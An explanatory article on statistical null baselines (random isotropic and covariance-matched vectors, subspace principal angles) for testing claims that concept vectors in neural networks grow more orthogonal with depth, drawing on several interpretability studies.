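# Null baselines for claims that concept vectors grow more orthogonal with depth in trained neural networks

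## What the claim says and how it is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of that list is the layer's width. A list of *d* numbers can also be treated as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, with a length and a direction, and any two such arrows make an angle. To study what a network represents, researchers often choose a set of concepts. At each layer, they find a direction in the activation space that stands for each concept and measure how close to perpendicular, or orthogonal, these directions are to one another. When the directions become closer to perpendicular towards the output, a common interpretation is that the network separates or refines its concepts as it processes the input.

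The angles between concept directions matter in practice because engineers use these directions to steer models. Steering adds a concept's direction to the activations, which pushes the output towards that concept. If two directions nearly coincide, steering towards one concept brings in the other. For example, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that trying to insert a necktie into a face image may also add a mustache.

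Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each. Every layer computes an update and adds it to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. An early layer's update stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The stream also has the same width at every layer, unlike the activations in many image networks.

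### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in one layer's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. This interpretation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions. Researchers commonly use one of two methods to find a concept vector.

The simpler recipe subtracts one average from another. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, applied it to 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each pole, with matched settings so that little but the concept differed. The team ran the stories through six models, recorded the residual stream at every layer, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each story (leaving out the first 50) and then over stories. The concept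 vector at a layer is

v = μ(concept) − μ(antagonist),

where μ is the average activation for one pole at that layer. The opposite is part of the definition: honesty set against some other antagonist would give a different vector.

The other method trains a linear probe, which predicts a label *y* from an activation *h* by a weighted sum, *y* = *w*·*h* + *b*. The weight vector *w* is the concept vector. Erogullari and colleagues warn that these weights, which are trained to separate the classes, also pick up noise and unrelated features of the data. They prefer the reverse regression, which predicts the activations from the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this gives the difference of means, up to a scale factor.

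*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the two recipes on a single contrast, reasoning against memorization, in a 28-layer network. Both vectors sort the examples almost perfectly at every layer, yet the cosine between them (1 would mean the same direction) averages only about 0.85. It exceeds 0.95 in the earliest layers, falls to a little over 0.75 near layer 15 and then rises again. Vectors that sort the examples well can therefore still point in different directions. Because the size of this disagreement varies with depth, the choice of recipe can change the shape of a curve plotted against depth.

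A concept's vector also changes from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows difference-of-means directions through the layers in which a concept becomes separable, and finds a mean cosine of 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of that range. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds drift of a similar size. Its typical steering direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.5 with the version two layers away, but with the version eight layers away the value is barely above that for random vectors. Averaging a concept's vectors across layers before comparing concepts would therefore mix nearly unrelated directions. It is sounder to compute the angles within each layer and then average them.

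### The cosine and its three averages

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A set of *K* concept vectors has *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,036 vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues give 536,130 cosines per layer. That is too many to read individually, so researchers reduce them to one number per layer and plot it against layer number in what is called a depth profile.

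Three reductions are in use. The mean signed cosine averages the cosines as they stand, the mean absolute cosine drops the signs first, and the mean squared cosine averages the squares. They can disagree about the same network. Take three concepts, hence three pairs, at three layers of an invented example:

| Layer | Cosines of the three pairs | Mean signed | Mean absolute | Mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
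| Early | 0.6, −0.6, 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Late | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At the early layer, two of the three pairs are far from orthogonal, but their cosines have opposite signs and cancel, so the signed mean is exactly zero. Anyone who plotted only the signed mean would conclude that the concepts start out orthogonal and become less so, even though the mean absolute cosine falls to a quarter of its starting value. The last two rows differ only in the squared mean, which gives more weight to a few large cosines than to many small ones.

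Cancellation between positive and negative cosines is a realistic worry. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.72 between the vectors for a category and one of its members, such as mammal and dog, and about −0.30 between the vectors that lead from a category to two different members. In the celebrity photographs that Erogullari and colleagues studied, attributes that often occur together, such as beard and mustache, have aligned vectors, while attributes that rarely do, such as mustache and makeup, have opposed ones. Signs can also depend on convention, since defining a vector as deception minus honesty instead of honesty minus deception flips the sign of every cosine that involves it. This flip does not change the mean absolute cosine or the mean squared cosine.

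For these reasons the mean absolute cosine is the better default, and a lower value means more orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues define a concept's orthogonality score as 1 minus its mean absolute cosine with all the others. To make vectors more orthogonal during training, they penalize squared cosines instead. For vectors of length one, their penalty is the sum of all squared cosines between different concepts, with each pair counted twice. Because the mean absolute cosine ignores sign, it is above zero even for unrelated vectors, so a measured value is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated vectors would give.

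Cosines between concept vectors are also easily confused with cosines between activations. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measures cosines between the last hidden states of different prompts and finds that they change little over the layers, staying around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. These values describe where whole inputs lie and do not determine which way the differences between classes of input point.

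### A curve that falls, rises and falls again

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, report that concepts overlap in earlier layers and separate in later ones. They filled 11 sentence templates of the form "The atomic number of Mg is" with 50 chemical elements and attributes such as atomic number, atomic mass and group. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 80 layers, and recorded the last token's activation at each layer, since in this kind of model only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. For each attribute and layer, they fitted a linear support vector regression, a probe for numerical targets, and then computed the cosines between the weight vectors of different attributes.

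The cosines start high, fall over the early layers, rise in the middle of the network and fall again towards the output. Lei and Cooper attribute the high start to token-level processing, before the model has captured any meaning. They interpret the rise as shared representation of attributes that really are correlated, and the last fall as the model separating features for its final decision. "More orthogonal with depth" therefore describes the two falls but not the rise between them. Comparing only the first layer with the last would miss that rise.

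In a second measurement, Lei and Cooper compressed the activations to 20 dimensions and fitted a linear map from the representation of one attribute to that of another. The map's accuracy falls, rises and falls again across the layers, as in the first measurement. This gives the first result some support, although the prompts come from the same family. Lei and Cooper attribute the high accuracy in the early layers to wording that the prompts share. If so, at least that part of the profile has little to do with concepts.

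To judge which cosines are large, Lei and Cooper draw a grey band around zero and treat anything outside it as a meaningful relationship between attributes. Their Appendix C explains the band. They sampled pairs of random vectors in a space of 8129 dimensions (the model's width is 8,192, so this looks like a slip of two digits, and a harmless one), computed the cosines and reported a 99.9% interval of ±0.0364. The printed formula is

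μ ± *z*σ/√*n*,

with μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the sampled cosines, *n* the number of pairs and *z* ≈ 3.29. That formula describes the uncertainty about the average random cosine, and it shrinks towards nothing as one samples more pairs. The reported interval must be something else. Single random cosines in *d* dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, and 3.29/√8129 is 0.0365. So the band almost certainly marks where 99.9% of single random cosines fall. For judging one pair at a time this is the more useful band, and the mistake seems to lie in the formula and not in the figure.

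A cosine outside the band shows only that it is larger than expected from two random directions, which can have a mundane cause. For example, atomic mass rises almost in step with atomic number, so probes for the two are trained on nearly the same target. The band is also flat across all 80 layers because the model's width is constant, so it cannot explain why a cosine curve changes with depth. The band is computed from random vectors and contains no information about the probes, so its narrowness does not support Appendix C's suggestion that the probe weights are effectively uncorrelated.

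### Opposite trends in vision and text

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, also ask how well networks keep concepts apart at different depths, with a different instrument. They take 50 examples of a concept, scale each activation to length one and average them to get a central axis. Around the axis they fit the narrowest cone that holds all 50 examples, and they cut it off at the smallest and largest activation length among them. The resulting region is the capsule. They then bring in 50 new examples of the concept and an equal number of examples without it, and define the disentanglement score as

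Dis = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻),

where ρ⁺ is the share of new examples that land inside the capsule and ρ⁻ the share of non-examples that do. The score is a precision: of the test items inside the region, how many belong there. A capsule that admits both kinds equally scores 0.5, and one that keeps out every non-example scores 1.

The scores for 1,000 visual concepts average barely above the floor, at 0.551 in one version of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and 0.504 in the vision part of Qwen2-VL-2B. About 94% of new examples fall inside their concept's capsule, so a score of 0.55 implies that roughly three quarters of the non-examples do too. Word-based concepts in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B score much higher, at 0.786.

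In several vision encoders, the score rises markedly towards the last layers. Tang and colleagues connect this with neural collapse, a late-training pattern in which the examples of each class bunch tightly around well-separated means. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score for text concepts generally falls with depth, most of all for word-based concepts. They link this to earlier findings that the identity and meaning of words are most explicit in early layers.

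For the last layers of a language model, Lei and Cooper report separation and Tang and colleagues report entanglement, but these findings contradict each other less directly than they seem to. One study covers about five numerical attributes in a very large model, and the other covers about a thousand groups of words in a small one. A capsule score is also different from a cosine between concept vectors. Two concepts can have orthogonal vectors and still have overlapping clouds of activations if the clouds are wide. The score is also sensitive to outliers. When Tang and colleagues trimmed the capsule boundaries to the central 80% of the fitting examples, it rose by 0.061 for visual concepts and by 0.201 for mathematical ones. Finally, a capsule's axis runs to the examples from the origin rather than from the non-examples, so any component that all activations share enters every axis.

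Other work finds no trend with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* finds the same blocks of related and unrelated steering directions at every depth in all four models, even though each direction rotates with depth until it is unrecognizable. It is therefore still disputed whether concepts grow more orthogonal with depth, less orthogonal, or neither, and the answer seems to vary with the network, the concepts and the measure.

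### Four explanations of a falling curve

If the mean absolute cosine does fall from layer to layer in a trained network, at least four things could produce the decline, alone or in combination.

The claim attributes the growing orthogonality to learned separation, meaning that training has led the network to give different concepts different directions in its later layers. There is evidence that training can have this kind of effect. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 between the difference vectors of different concepts in pretrained image encoders, against 0.32 in an encoder with random weights. But this result compares different networks, so it doesn't show whether the separation increases across the layers of a single network.

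The width of the space could also explain the trend. Random directions get closer to orthogonal as the number of dimensions grows, so in an image network whose layers widen with depth, the cosines can shrink even if the relation between the concepts stays the same. The residual stream of a transformer has constant width, so width cannot cause a trend there, though it still affects which cosines count as small.

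Concept vectors may instead grow more orthogonal because the overall spread of the activations changes. Activations are usually anisotropic, meaning that they fill their space unevenly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that even at the input, the cosines between token embeddings are mostly positive in almost all models. Subtracting one class mean from another removes a component that all activations share, but not the unequal spread. When activations vary mainly along a few directions, vectors computed from them tend to line up with those directions whatever the labels are. If the spread becomes more even in later layers, every cosine falls, including those between vectors computed from meaningless groupings of the same examples.

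Researchers estimate each concept vector from a finite sample, so it contains noise. When Scherbakov and colleagues used only 8 stories per pole, two independent estimates of the same concept vector had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 with each other. With 128 stories the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and between two halves of the full set it exceeded 0.99. Two different concepts whose vectors contain as much independent noise as the 8-story estimates look far more orthogonal than they are. If the noise grows with depth, the vectors will appear to grow more orthogonal. Noise can also affect early layers. The directions in *Geometric Evolution Maps* are typically noisy before the concept becomes separable, which would make those layers look misleadingly orthogonal. Classification accuracy is a poor check for this noise, because even the 8-story vectors ranked a held-out story from the right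 pole above one from the wrong pole 81% to 93% of the time.

To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the curve would look like if the claim were false. A null hypothesis states that case precisely, for instance that the concept vectors at a given layer are no closer to orthogonal than vectors from randomly relabelled examples. The null distribution is the spread of values that the statistic takes when the null hypothesis holds. Researchers usually obtain it by simulation. They generate random vectors or shuffle labels many times, compute the statistic each time, and see where the real value falls among the results. If a thousand shuffles give mean absolute cosines between 0.10 and 0.14 and the real concepts give 0.12, the real labels have no detectable effect on the statistic. If the real concepts give 0.05, that is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it doesn't rule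 out other explanations that the null hypothesis didn't include.

The null distribution has to be for the same statistic as the claim. Lei and Cooper's band suits single cosines and is too wide for an average over many pairs, which varies less. The band is also for testing whether a cosine is larger than expected by chance, whereas the orthogonality claim is about cosines falling with depth. Once a curve falls into the band, it is indistinguishable from that of random directions, which would happen if the concepts were well separated but also if the vectors were pure noise.

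## Random directions in a space of the same width

The simplest null hypothesis treats the concept vectors as random directions, with every direction in the layer's space equally likely. Statisticians call such vectors isotropic, and the distribution of cosines between them is the isotropic null. This distribution depends only on the width of the layer and the number of concept vectors. It does not depend on the activations, the labels or the network's training, which makes it easy to calculate but limits what a comparison with it can establish.

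### The distribution of a random cosine

If *u* and *v* are independent random unit vectors in *d* dimensions, with all directions equally likely, we can rotate the space so that *v* lies along the first axis. The cosine between *u* and *v* is then the first coordinate of *u*. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry all *d* of them have the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is 1/*d*. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean cosine is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√*d*.

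The full distribution follows from slicing the sphere of unit vectors. Those with first coordinate *z* form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − *z*²), whose size is proportional to (1 − *z*²)^((*d*−2)/2). The surface of the large sphere is also slanted at that height, so a thin slice contains more of it, by a factor of 1/√(1 − *z*²). Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine:

f(z) = C (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), with C = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)).

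Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and *C* is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) state this density in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* and prove that the angles approach a normal distribution around 90° as the dimension grows. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In thousands of dimensions the exponent is so large that the cosine is almost always close to zero.

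Averaging |*z*| over this density gives a mean absolute cosine of 2*C*/(*d* − 1), which for large *d* is very nearly √(2/(π*d*)), or 0.80/√*d*. At four common widths the formulas give:

| Width *d* | Standard deviation of one cosine | Mean absolute cosine | Mean squared cosine | Range of 95% of single cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.0156 | ±0.244 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.0039 | ±0.122 |
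| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.00049 | ±0.043 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.00024 | ±0.031 |

The row for 64 dimensions matters even in large language models, because a transformer's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, often work in only 64 dimensions each. A cosine of 0.1 between two concept vectors is unremarkable inside such a head but more than six standard deviations from zero in a residual stream 4,096 dimensions wide.

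To simulate the null, one draws *d* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length. Drawing the coordinates uniformly between 0 and 1 would be a mistake, because the vectors would share a positive mean and their cosines would cluster around 0.75.

Researchers sometimes also give the random vectors the same lengths as the real concept vectors. This doesn't affect cosines, because a cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, and doubling the length of *u* doubles both. Matching lengths does matter for raw dot products, whose standard deviation under the null is ‖*u*‖‖*v*‖/√*d*. If concept vectors in a stream 4,096 wide had length 10 in an early layer and 100 in a late one, the standard deviation of random dot products would rise from about 1.6 to about 156. Length also matters in steering experiments, where a longer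 vector changes the activations more.

### Single pairs, averages and extremes

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use the spread of single random cosines as a baseline. They study search systems that represent each passage as a vector of 768 numbers, and they subtract the vector of a human-written passage from that of its machine-written version. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so about 99.7% of such cosines fall within ±0.108. For each collection of texts, they average the cosines between pairs of difference vectors and compare the average with this range. They interpret an average above the range as a sign of a consistent direction from human to machine text, and they report this pattern for most collections, with weaker effects in a few.

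Huang and colleagues call the random range an idealized reference, because real text vectors are not isotropic. As a second check, they flip the sign of each difference vector at random and recompute their averages. This preserves the geometry of the data but removes any shared orientation. The check works for signed averages, but flipping finished concept vectors can't test the orthogonality claim, because it doesn't change any absolute or squared cosine.

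Cai and colleagues note that the cosines of any two different pairs of random vectors are independent, even if the pairs share a vector, so the variance of an average over *N* pairs is 1/*N* of the variance for one pair. The standard deviation of the mean absolute cosine is about 0.60/√(*dN*). Six concepts form 15 pairs, and at a width of 2,048 their mean absolute cosine has an expected value of 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.0034. A mean between roughly 0.011 and 0.024 is therefore compatible with random directions.

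The null distribution becomes very narrow when there are many concepts. For 1,036 random directions (the number of concept vectors in Scherbakov and colleagues' set) in a layer 4,096 wide, the mean absolute cosine has an expected value of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of about 0.00001. Almost any real set of concepts would differ from this null with very high statistical significance, so the size of the difference is more informative than the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis holds).

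A claim about the most closely aligned pair in a set needs to be compared with the most closely aligned pair among the same number of random vectors. Cai and colleagues work out how the smallest angle among *n* random vectors behaves. In their example of 50 vectors in 30 dimensions, a cosine as large as 0.615 can arise by chance, although the standard deviation of a single cosine is only 0.18. For 1,036 random vectors of width 4,096, their high-dimensional formula gives a largest cosine of about 0.07 among the 536,130 pairs, so a concept pair with that cosine, picked from a set of the same size and width, is not unusual.

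### Layers of different width

A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so the expected absolute cosine between random isotropic directions is also the same at every layer. This null provides a level for comparison but cannot produce a trend with depth. For example, if the mean absolute cosine between concept vectors in a 2,048-dimensional stream falls from 0.10 in an early layer to 0.03 in a late one, the expected value for random directions is 0.018 in both layers.

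Many image networks widen with depth. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the four main stages output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Each channel maps where a learned pattern occurs in the image, and averaging each one over the image gives an activation vector with one entry per channel. Across the four stages, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions falls from 0.063 to 0.044, 0.031 and 0.022, and the mean absolute cosine falls from 0.050 to 0.018. A plot of these values would show vectors growing more orthogonal with depth because of the increasing width alone, without any learning.

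Whether this artefact makes the null rise or fall with depth depends on how researchers turn the maps into vectors. Some join the values at every position into one long vector. For standard-size images, the first stage of ResNet-50 produces 256 maps of 56 × 56 positions, or 802,816 values, and the last stage produces 2,048 maps of 7 × 7, or 100,352. The space therefore shrinks with depth, and the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions rises from 0.0011 to 0.0032.

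Dividing each layer's mean absolute cosine by its random value removes the effect of width when the vectors are random, but it distorts real similarity, which need not shrink as the space grows. If two related concepts keep a cosine of 0.3 throughout the network, that cosine is 4.8 standard deviations at a width of 256 and 13.6 at a width of 2,048. The corrected curve would therefore rise as if the concepts were becoming more similar. Plotting the uncorrected curve and the random value together avoids this problem.

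### Approaching the random floor and going below it

The value expected from random directions is often called the random floor, but real vectors can go below it. Reports of growing orthogonality tend to confuse two findings. Concept vectors may approach the floor, ending up about as unrelated as random directions, or they may go below it, ending up closer to perpendicular than chance would make them. Only the second finding supports the claim that the concepts are more orthogonal than random.

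A mean squared cosine that approaches 1/*d* is weak evidence for learned separation, because pure noise that favours no direction would also bring it there. Such noise cannot, on average, bring it below 1/*d*, so a value clearly below 1/*d* is more interesting, though also harder to obtain.

The test for it looks at the lower tail of the null distribution. Suppose a researcher has six concept vectors at a width of 2,048, hence 15 pairs:

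1. Square the 15 cosines and multiply each square by 2,048. Under the null, each product behaves like the square of a standard normal variable.
2. Add the products. The sum follows, very nearly, a chi-square distribution with 15 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of 15 independent squares of this kind. Its mean is 15.
3. Compare the sum with 7.26, the value below which only 5% of that distribution lies.

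Dividing 7.26 by 15 gives 0.48, so the mean squared cosine must be below about 0.48/*d*. Here that limit is 0.00024, compared with an expected value of 0.00049. The typical deviation from a right angle would have to drop from 1.27° to less than 0.88°. This difference is too small to see on a plot with a vertical axis from 0 to 1.

The calculation treats the 15 cosines as jointly independent, which is slightly wrong. If *a* nearly coincides with *b* and *b* with *c*, then *a* must lie close to *c*. For six vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the error is negligible. When the number of concepts is a sizeable fraction of the width, it is safer to draw that many random vectors a few thousand times and take the cutoff from the simulated cosines.

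The cutoff depends heavily on the number of concepts. With three concepts, the mean squared cosine must fall below 0.12/*d*; with twenty, it must fall below 0.84/*d*. A study of a few concepts can therefore fail the test even if training has made them somewhat more orthogonal than random. Noise in the estimated vectors makes failure more likely, because it raises the mean squared cosine of even perfectly orthogonal concepts towards the value expected for random directions.

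At most *d* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *d* dimensions. For *K* concepts with *K* greater than *d*, the mean squared cosine between pairs is at least (*K* − *d*)/(*d*(*K* − 1)). For 1,000 concepts in the 64 dimensions of an attention head, this minimum is 0.94/*d*, only 6% below the random value of 1/*d*. In a network that widens with depth, the minimum falls from layer to layer and reaches zero once the width equals the number of concepts.

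Existing tests of randomness often check the wrong tail for this purpose. Cai and colleagues propose an isotropy test that rejects randomness when the smallest angle between vectors is too small, so it detects vectors that crowd together. In their simulations in five dimensions, it rejected isotropy for 99% of samples whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, and for 18% when the correlation was 0.5. It has no power to detect vectors that are too nearly perpendicular, so passing such a test does not show whether the concepts lie below the floor.

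A result below the floor can also come from the method. Principal components, the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, have cosines of exactly zero with one another whatever the network has learned. The orthogonality penalty used by Erogullari and colleagues is designed to make vectors more nearly perpendicular. But activations usually occupy far fewer effective dimensions than the layer has, so the squared cosines between vectors computed from them can stay well above 1/*d* even when the concepts are unrelated.

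### Comparing subspaces

A single direction is sometimes not enough to represent what a probe has learned. A probe that chooses among four answers has four weight vectors, which span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums. Researchers compare two subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. They find each remaining angle the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

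Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add the squared cosines of the principal angles to get a single number. For two *m*-dimensional subspaces, the sum ranges from 0 when they are orthogonal to *m* when they coincide. If both are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, the sum equals the number of axes they share. They also compare the measured values with a reference distribution from random subspaces.

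The expected overlap between two random *m*-dimensional subspaces follows from the single-vector null. Given an orthonormal basis for each subspace, the sum of the squared principal cosines equals the sum of the *m*² squared cosines between the two sets of basis vectors. Each of these squared cosines has an expected value of 1/*d*, so the expected total is *m*²/*d*. Large random subspaces are therefore not close to orthogonal, even where single random vectors are. For example, two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap, on average, as much as if they had 5.3 dimensions in common.

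Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train two probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One predicts the correct answer to a question and the other predicts the answer the model will give. On three benchmarks with four options per question, the mean principal angle between the two probes' subspaces is about 60° to 80° in the early and middle layers and rises to nearly 90° in the late ones, approaching the angle expected between random directions.

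For comparison, 100 pairs of random subspaces of matching size had a mean principal angle of about 88.7°. The mean is below 90° because principal angles cannot exceed a right angle, so every chance deviation lowers it. The 1.3° gap is plausible because at a width of about 4,000, a typical random cosine corresponds to a deviation of 0.9°, and searching for the best-aligned directions increases it. The late layers come close to this baseline, so their two subspaces are about as unrelated as random ones, but this does not show that they are more orthogonal than random.

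Across eight benchmarks, Park and colleagues found that larger angles between the two probes go with more frequent disagreement between the answer probe and the model. The rank correlation is 0.976 in Llama and a non-significant 0.619 in Qwen. This suggests that the angle reflects more than noise, but part of the correlation may come from how the probes are trained. When a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, both probes train on the same label for 90% of the examples and would tend to find similar directions.

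Park and colleagues also project the activations onto each subspace and measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly the two projections arrange the same examples. In the late layers the similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The projections are therefore related even though the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, which Park and colleagues attribute to the uneven spread of the activations. Nearly orthogonal directions can thus still carry overlapping information about the inputs.

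Attention heads show the opposite trend with depth. In *Flag Varieties*, Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) examine the weights each head uses to form its queries, the vectors that determine which other tokens it attends to. These weights span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Xiao et al. measure the overlap between two heads' subspaces as the sum of squared principal cosines divided by 64, so that 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical, and average it over all pairs of heads in a layer. The expected overlap between random subspaces is 64/*d*.

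| Model | Width | Random expectation | Mean overlap | Layers above the random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 768 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 768 | 0.083 | 0.188 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 16 of 16 |

In trained GPT-2 the overlap rises from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last, so the query subspaces become less orthogonal with depth. The isotropic null can't explain this rise, because the width is constant. The heads don't have to overlap in either model, since twelve subspaces of 64 dimensions fit exactly into GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and Llama's 32 heads fit exactly into 2,048.

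The comparison between the two models depends on whether one subtracts the baseline or divides by it. GPT-2 has the larger raw overlap and exceeds its random expectation by more, 0.105 against 0.069, but Llama's overlap is 3.2 times its random value, while GPT-2's is 2.3 times. Xiao and colleagues point out that an average of this kind cannot distinguish a few identical heads from many heads that overlap slightly.

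## Random vectors matched to each layer's activations

Vectors computed from real activations tend to lie along the directions in which those activations vary most, which the isotropic null doesn't account for. A more realistic null treats the concept vectors at a layer as random draws with the same covariance as the layer's activations. This covariance-matched null can change with depth even when the width stays the same.

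### How far real activations are from isotropic

The covariance matrix Σ of a layer's activations is a *d* × *d* matrix with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) calls a space isotropic when Σ is approximately a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the variance is nearly the same in every direction. Anisotropy is any departure from this. Many papers also use the word for activations whose average is far from the origin, but a shared average affects cosines differently and needs separate treatment.

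A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so coordinates with high variance can dominate it. For example, suppose two random vectors have 768 coordinates each, and the same coordinate is typically ±30 in both while the others are ±1. The large coordinate contributes 900 or −900 to the dot product, while the other 767 contributions mostly cancel and add up to about ±28. The cosine is therefore about 0.54 or −0.54, depending almost entirely on whether the large coordinates have the same sign.

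Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how badly isotropic directions represent this situation. They built a steering vector against sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) from 128 pairs of examples at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They then computed its cosine with 320 isotropic random directions and with 320 random directions confined to the eight leading principal components of the activations. The standard deviation of the cosines was 0.014 for the isotropic directions and 0.338 for the confined ones, 24 times as large. If the steering vector lay entirely in the eight components, the standard deviation would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value implies that roughly nine tenths of the vector's squared length lies in those eight directions, out of 5,120.

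Researchers nevertheless often judge concept vectors against isotropic random vectors. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats an absolute cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance in models 2,560 to 4,096 wide, although at a width of 2,560 it is only 2.5 standard deviations. In one of those models, Qwen-3.5 9B, steering vectors for different cues have cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above that threshold, yet steering has no effect on the model's behaviour.

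Comparisons between subspaces can produce even larger multiples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates a four-dimensional subspace for a persona contrast in each of four domains, such as medicine and code. The average overlap between domains is 0.513, about 657 times the isotropic expectation of 4/5,120. But a contrast between topics, used for comparison, has an overlap of 0.455, about 580 times the same expectation, so a multiple of several hundred does little to distinguish the persona contrast from the topic contrast.

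### The variance of a cosine when the spread is unequal

A short calculation gives the size of the cosines to expect. Let *u* and *v* be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, and write both in coordinates along the principal axes of the activations. Each vector's coordinate along axis *i* has variance λᵢ, the *i*th eigenvalue of Σ, and its coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated.

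The dot product is the sum of the products *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. Each product has mean zero and variance λᵢ², because the two factors are independent and each has variance λᵢ. The products are also uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to Σᵢλᵢ², which equals tr(Σ²), where tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of each vector has an expected value of Σᵢλᵢ, or tr(Σ). Dividing the variance of the dot product by the product of the two expected squared lengths gives

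Var(cos) ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/PR, with PR = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ².

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It equals *k* when *k* axes have equal variance and the rest have none. Covariance eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 8²/20, or 3.2. For isotropic vectors, PR equals the full width *d*, and the formula gives the usual cosine variance of 1/*d* for random directions. A layer's covariance therefore affects the typical cosine as if the width were reduced from *d* to PR. The mean absolute cosine is about 0.80/√PR.

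Suppose a transformer has a residual stream 2,048 wide, and the participation ratio of its activations rises from 20 in an early layer to 200 in a late one:

| Layer | Participation ratio | Standard deviation of one cosine | Matched null: mean absolute cosine | Isotropic null: mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Late | 200 | 0.071 | 0.06 | 0.018 |

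The matched null falls by a factor of three, although its calculation uses no concepts. A network can produce such a change just by shrinking the few high-variance directions relative to the others. This rescaling preserves information, and later weights can compensate for it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes the general point that any invertible linear change to a hidden layer, if undone by the next weights, leaves the model's outputs the same but changes the distances between its activations. Such a change also alters the angles between them.

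Suppose that six real concepts have a mean absolute cosine of 0.19 in the early layer and 0.06 in the late one. The matched null accounts for the whole decline. If the late value were 0.03 instead, the two nulls would lead to opposite conclusions. Because 0.03 is above the isotropic value of 0.018, the concepts would look less orthogonal than isotropic random vectors. But 0.03 is also about half of the matched value, and with 15 pairs the standard deviation of the matched mean is roughly 0.011, so the concepts would be more orthogonal than most sets of random vectors with the layer's own spread. The matched null is the relevant one for a claim about concepts, because vectors computed from these activations can't easily be as close to orthogonal as isotropic random vectors.

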